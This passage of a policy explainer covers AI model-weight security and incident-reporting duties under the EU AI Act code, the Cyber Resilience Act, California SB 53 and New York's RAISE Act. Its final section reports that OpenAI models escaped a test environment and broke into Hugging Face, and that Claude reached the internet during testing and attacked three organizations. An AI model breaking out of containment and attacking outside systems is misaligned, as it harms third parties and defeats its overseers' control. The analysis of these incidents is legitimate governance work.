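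| Purpose | Examples | Specific to AI? |
|---|---|---|
| General security | Multifactor authentication, phishing filters, software updates | No |
| Protecting stored weights | A register of every copy, strong encryption, confidential computing | Ordinary methods applied to weights |
| Limiting access through software | Output limits, a review of permissions every six months, few people with unrestricted access | Ordinary methods applied to weights |
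| Guarding against insiders | Background checks, sandboxes that stop a model from copying itself out, checks for tampered training data | The sandboxes and data checks are |
| Checking that the controls work | Outside reviews, simulated attacks, bug bounties, tests of staff integrity | No |

A company may replace a listed control with another that achieves the same objective, but it must justify the change in a report to the AI Office. The report must also describe how far the company's security follows standards or guidance such as RAND's. The AI Office therefore receives much of the information that outsiders lack when assessing a lab's security level. The public gets at most a summary with sensitive details removed.

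The security commitment doesn't apply to a model that is less capable than one anyone can already download. This is sensible, because a thief would have little reason to steal the weaker one.

### Deadlines for serious incidents

The code gives signatories between two and 15 days to send a first report. The time runs from when the company learns of its model's involvement in the incident:

- Two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.
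- Five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights and cyberattacks.
- Ten days for a death.
- Fifteen days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU rules protecting fundamental rights.

A company has less time to report a theft than a death, possibly because authorities can still limit the damage from a theft if they hear about it early.

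The company must report once it is reasonably likely, even if not certain, that its model was involved. It must send updates on an unresolved case at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The Commission published a form for these reports in November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*.

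It is less clear which incidents are serious enough to report, as Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* also points out. Under the code, "exfiltration" of weights includes unauthorized access, even if nobody copies them. An engineer who opens a weight file without approval might fit that definition, but the code doesn't specify whether this would be a serious breach.

### Exploited flaws under the Cyber Resilience Act

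Companies used to share vulnerability information with authorities mostly by choice (Werry, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues, 2026, *Get Ready*). The Cyber Resilience Act now requires manufacturers to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and any severe incident that affects a product's security.

The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* sets out a reporting duty with three stages. The manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of an exploited vulnerability or severe incident, and a full notification within 72 hours. The final report is due 14 days after a fix or workaround becomes available for an exploited vulnerability, or within a month for a severe incident.

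Manufacturers send these reports through a single online platform. According to the *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026) from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, open-source software stewards must also report, to the extent that they are involved in developing the product. Stewards are organizations, such as foundations, that support open-source projects, so a volunteer who maintains a library alone isn't one.

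According to the law firm Freshfields, a vulnerability counts as exploited when there is reliable evidence that a malicious attacker has used it. A flaw that only well-meaning researchers have exploited doesn't qualify, so Hacktron's attack on OpenAI's forum wouldn't by itself have required a report, even if the duty had applied in July.

Manufacturers that learn of an exploited flaw in a product they no longer support still have to report it, according to Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations*. The information can come from anywhere, including a customer's complaint or a news story, but manufacturers don't have to search their old products for past attacks. A company that doesn't read its security inbox could miss the 24-hour deadline without realizing it.

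The Act has no special category for AI models, but it covers AI products that people install or buy as devices, such as a desktop chatbot, an AI web browser, a coding agent or a smart speaker. It also covers the manufacturer's remote servers if the product can't perform one of its functions without them. A company may therefore have to report an exploited flaw in the servers behind its phone app. A chatbot that people use only through a website is mostly outside the Act. It is less clear whether the Act covers open-weight models, because it defines software as computer code and weights are numbers.

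### California and New York

California's SB 53 covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU threshold. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have extra duties, including publishing a safety framework. The framework must describe how the company protects unreleased model weights and responds to incidents, and the company must review it every year, according to Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law?*.

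The law doesn't list any security controls. Each company describes its own, and the state can fine it up to $1 million per violation for not following them. The fines make published promises enforceable, but they also give companies a reason to write vague ones, which are harder to break. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the maximum fine for one violation is 0.2% of revenue, compared with a maximum of at least 3% in the EU.

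Developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent threat to the public. The theft of model weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury, under the definition quoted in Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). If a foreign intelligence service stole a developer's best model, the state might therefore not hear of the theft until someone had used the model to hurt people.

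Law firms disagree about who must report incidents under California's frontier AI law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) says the duty applies to large developers, while ZwillGen says it applies to all developers of frontier models. ZwillGen's reading fits the statute better, because the reporting clause isn't limited to large companies. But only large developers face the fines, so the duty is weaker for other frontier developers.

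New York's RAISE Act isn't in force yet. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed amendments on March 27, 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that the amendments bring the act closer to California's law and let the state's Department of Financial Services make and enforce rules. The amendments also replaced thresholds based on the cost of computing power with the same $500 million revenue threshold, according to the National Law Review. The act requires large developers to publish and follow a risk management framework, according to the law firm Davis Polk.

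New York's law differs from California's mainly in its deadline for incident reports, which is 72 hours, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The report can be short. It must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a plain description and whether the company was using the model internally, according to IRMI, a publisher on risk and insurance. Because New York's law follows California's, it probably also excludes thefts that injure nobody, though the department's rules may settle this.

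### Federal law and voluntary guidance

No US federal statute specifically requires an AI developer to secure its model weights, report their theft or accept reports of flaws from outsiders. More general laws, such as those on what companies must tell investors, may apply.

The White House has tried to limit state AI laws through an executive order that relies on Justice Department lawsuits and reduced broadband funding, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York’s AI safety and transparency bill*. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so developers still have to comply with SB 53 unless a court or Congress overrides it.

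Voluntary guidance contains more technical detail. The UK government's Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI, published in January 2025, has 13 principles for organizations that build or run AI systems. Much of it covers ordinary security, such as access control and plans for handling incidents. The parts specific to AI cover problems such as data poisoning and model extraction. The European standards body ETSI used the code as the basis for a technical specification in 2025 and then for a European standard, EN 304 223. All three are voluntary, but a customer could require a supplier to follow the standard by contract.

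NIST's draft Cyber AI Profile, from December 2025, applies the agency's general Cybersecurity Framework to three tasks: securing AI systems, using AI for defense, and resisting attacks that use AI. Only the first is mainly about protecting a company's models. In August 2025, NIST also proposed overlays that would adapt its SP 800-53 catalogue to AI, with separate versions for uses such as generative AI and AI agents. The draft SL5 standard adapts the same catalogue. The profile and the overlays are voluntary for private companies.

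### A theft of weights in March 2027

Suppose a developer discovers on Monday, March 1, 2027 that an intruder has used an employee's stolen login to copy the weights of its best model. The company sells in the EU, California and New York, has signed the EU code, and is large enough to be covered by both state laws. As far as it knows, nobody has been hurt.

| Who must be told | What triggers the duty | Deadline | What stays confidential |
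|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | The theft itself | March 6 | Trade secrets and other confidential details in the report |
| EU authorities, through the Cyber Resilience Act's platform | An exploited flaw in one of the company's products, or a severe incident affecting a product | March 2 for the warning and March 4 for the full notification, if triggered | Authorities can limit further sharing, but affected users must be told |
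| California's Office of Emergency Services | Death or bodily injury resulting from the theft | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if the danger is imminent | The report is exempt from the state's public records law |
| New York's Department of Financial Services | Probably the same as in California | 72 hours | Depends on state records law and the department's rules |
| US federal government | No duty specific to AI | None | Not applicable |

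On these facts, the company has to tell only the EU AI Office. The stolen login wasn't a flaw in a product, and nobody was injured. No rule in the table requires the company to announce the theft to the public.

If the intruder instead got in through a flaw in the company's own coding tool, which customers in the EU also install, the company would have 24 hours to send the early warning, because other customers may be exposed to the same attack. It would also have to tell affected users about the flaw and what they can do about it. If the intruder copied customers' conversations as well, the EU's data protection law would normally give the company 72 hours to notify a privacy regulator.

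An injury would trigger reporting requirements in both states. If the company learned on June 1 that someone had used the stolen model to hurt people, it would have to report to New York by June 4 and to California by June 16. The company would first have to connect the harm to the theft, which could be difficult if the attacker ran the model on his own computers and left no record of it.

If the company hadn't signed the EU code, the five-day deadline wouldn't bind it. It would still have to report serious incidents without undue delay, but it could argue that a theft that harmed nobody wasn't serious enough to report.

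### Reports from companies and reports from researchers

The deadlines in the table are for incident reports, which a company sends to an authority after something has gone wrong. A company could meet all of them and still have no address where a researcher could report a vulnerability, such as an open database like DeepSeek's, before an attacker finds it.

The EU code requires signatories to provide secure channels for outsiders to report security issues, and to run bug bounties where appropriate to the risk. The bounties concern the company's public-facing systems, so the code doesn't clearly require payment for jailbreaks. Signatories must also tell users and other outsiders about any direct channels for reporting serious incidents.

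The Cyber Resilience Act will make a coordinated disclosure policy a legal requirement for many more companies. From December 2027, manufacturers must have one, along with a contact address for reporting vulnerabilities. NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) confirms that these full product rules take effect more than a year after the duty to report exploited flaws. The UK code also calls for a published disclosure policy, but it is voluntary.

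California and New York don't require developers to accept researchers' reports. Both provide for a state channel that the public can use to report critical safety incidents, but a researcher who finds a flaw before it has caused harm usually has no such incident to report. California also requires large developers to let employees report dangers anonymously inside the company, according to BillTrack50, but outside researchers can't use that channel.

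None of these rules gives researchers a general promise of safe harbor, so for that they still depend on the companies' voluntary policies.

### The danger of a list of unfixed flaws

The Cyber Resilience Act requires a warning within 24 hours, often before there is a fix. cyberresilienceact.eu's *A Newly Adopted Delegated Act Lets Authorities Hit Pause on Vulnerability Disclosure* points out that the reports together form a constantly updated register of the most dangerous unfixed flaws in Europe. Anyone who broke into the reporting platform could learn where to attack. An intelligence agency with access might prefer to use a flaw rather than help fix it.

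The main reply is that the duty covers only flaws that attackers already use. Those attackers know about the flaw whether or not it is reported, and an early warning can help other potential victims protect themselves. The thousands of unexploited flaws that Claude has found in open-source software don't belong on the register. The EU has also adopted rules that let the authority receiving a report delay passing it on when sharing would be too risky.

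This is a good answer for the first warning, which can be brief. It is less convincing for the 72-hour notification, because a flaw known to one criminal group can do much more damage once hundreds know it. The power to delay sharing also offers no protection if an intruder breaks into the first authority's systems. Manufacturers should therefore describe the danger and any workaround early, but leave out the exact method of attack until a fix exists, unless the authority needs it to protect someone.

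A report of stolen weights carries a similar risk if it explains how the thief got in. The risk is smaller, though, because the vulnerability is usually in the developer's own systems, and the developer can often fix it before the five days are up.

### The EU's inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

Attacks by AI companies' own models are the first test of the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic reported that Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organizations.

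Both companies gave the AI Office documents voluntarily. The office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), which draws on Euronews reporting. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, didn't name the companies but said the requests covered security, external evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models. The security questions include whether models run in environments they can't break out of.

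Bloomberg reported on December 4 that formal investigations could open in December 2026 or be delayed until January. Stanciuc (2026) adds in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission wants to know whether the breaches affected any EU-based organizations. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent the requests and was assessing both companies' replies.

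The main legal dispute is whether the AI Act's exemption for research covers tests of unreleased models. Some lawyers argue that it does, which would put those tests outside the Commission's authority. People familiar with the case told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Article 55 gives this view some support because it requires companies to assess and reduce systemic risks from a model's development as well as its sale or use. The companies can reply that this general duty doesn't override a specific exemption.

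Timing may also matter, because OpenAI disclosed its breach in July, after the duties had begun but before the Commission gained its enforcement powers on August 2. The Commission may have a stronger case if it can show that a company's risk assessments or containment were still inadequate after that date.

Such cases also require specialist staff. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a Pour Demain report that found the AI Office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended having at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.
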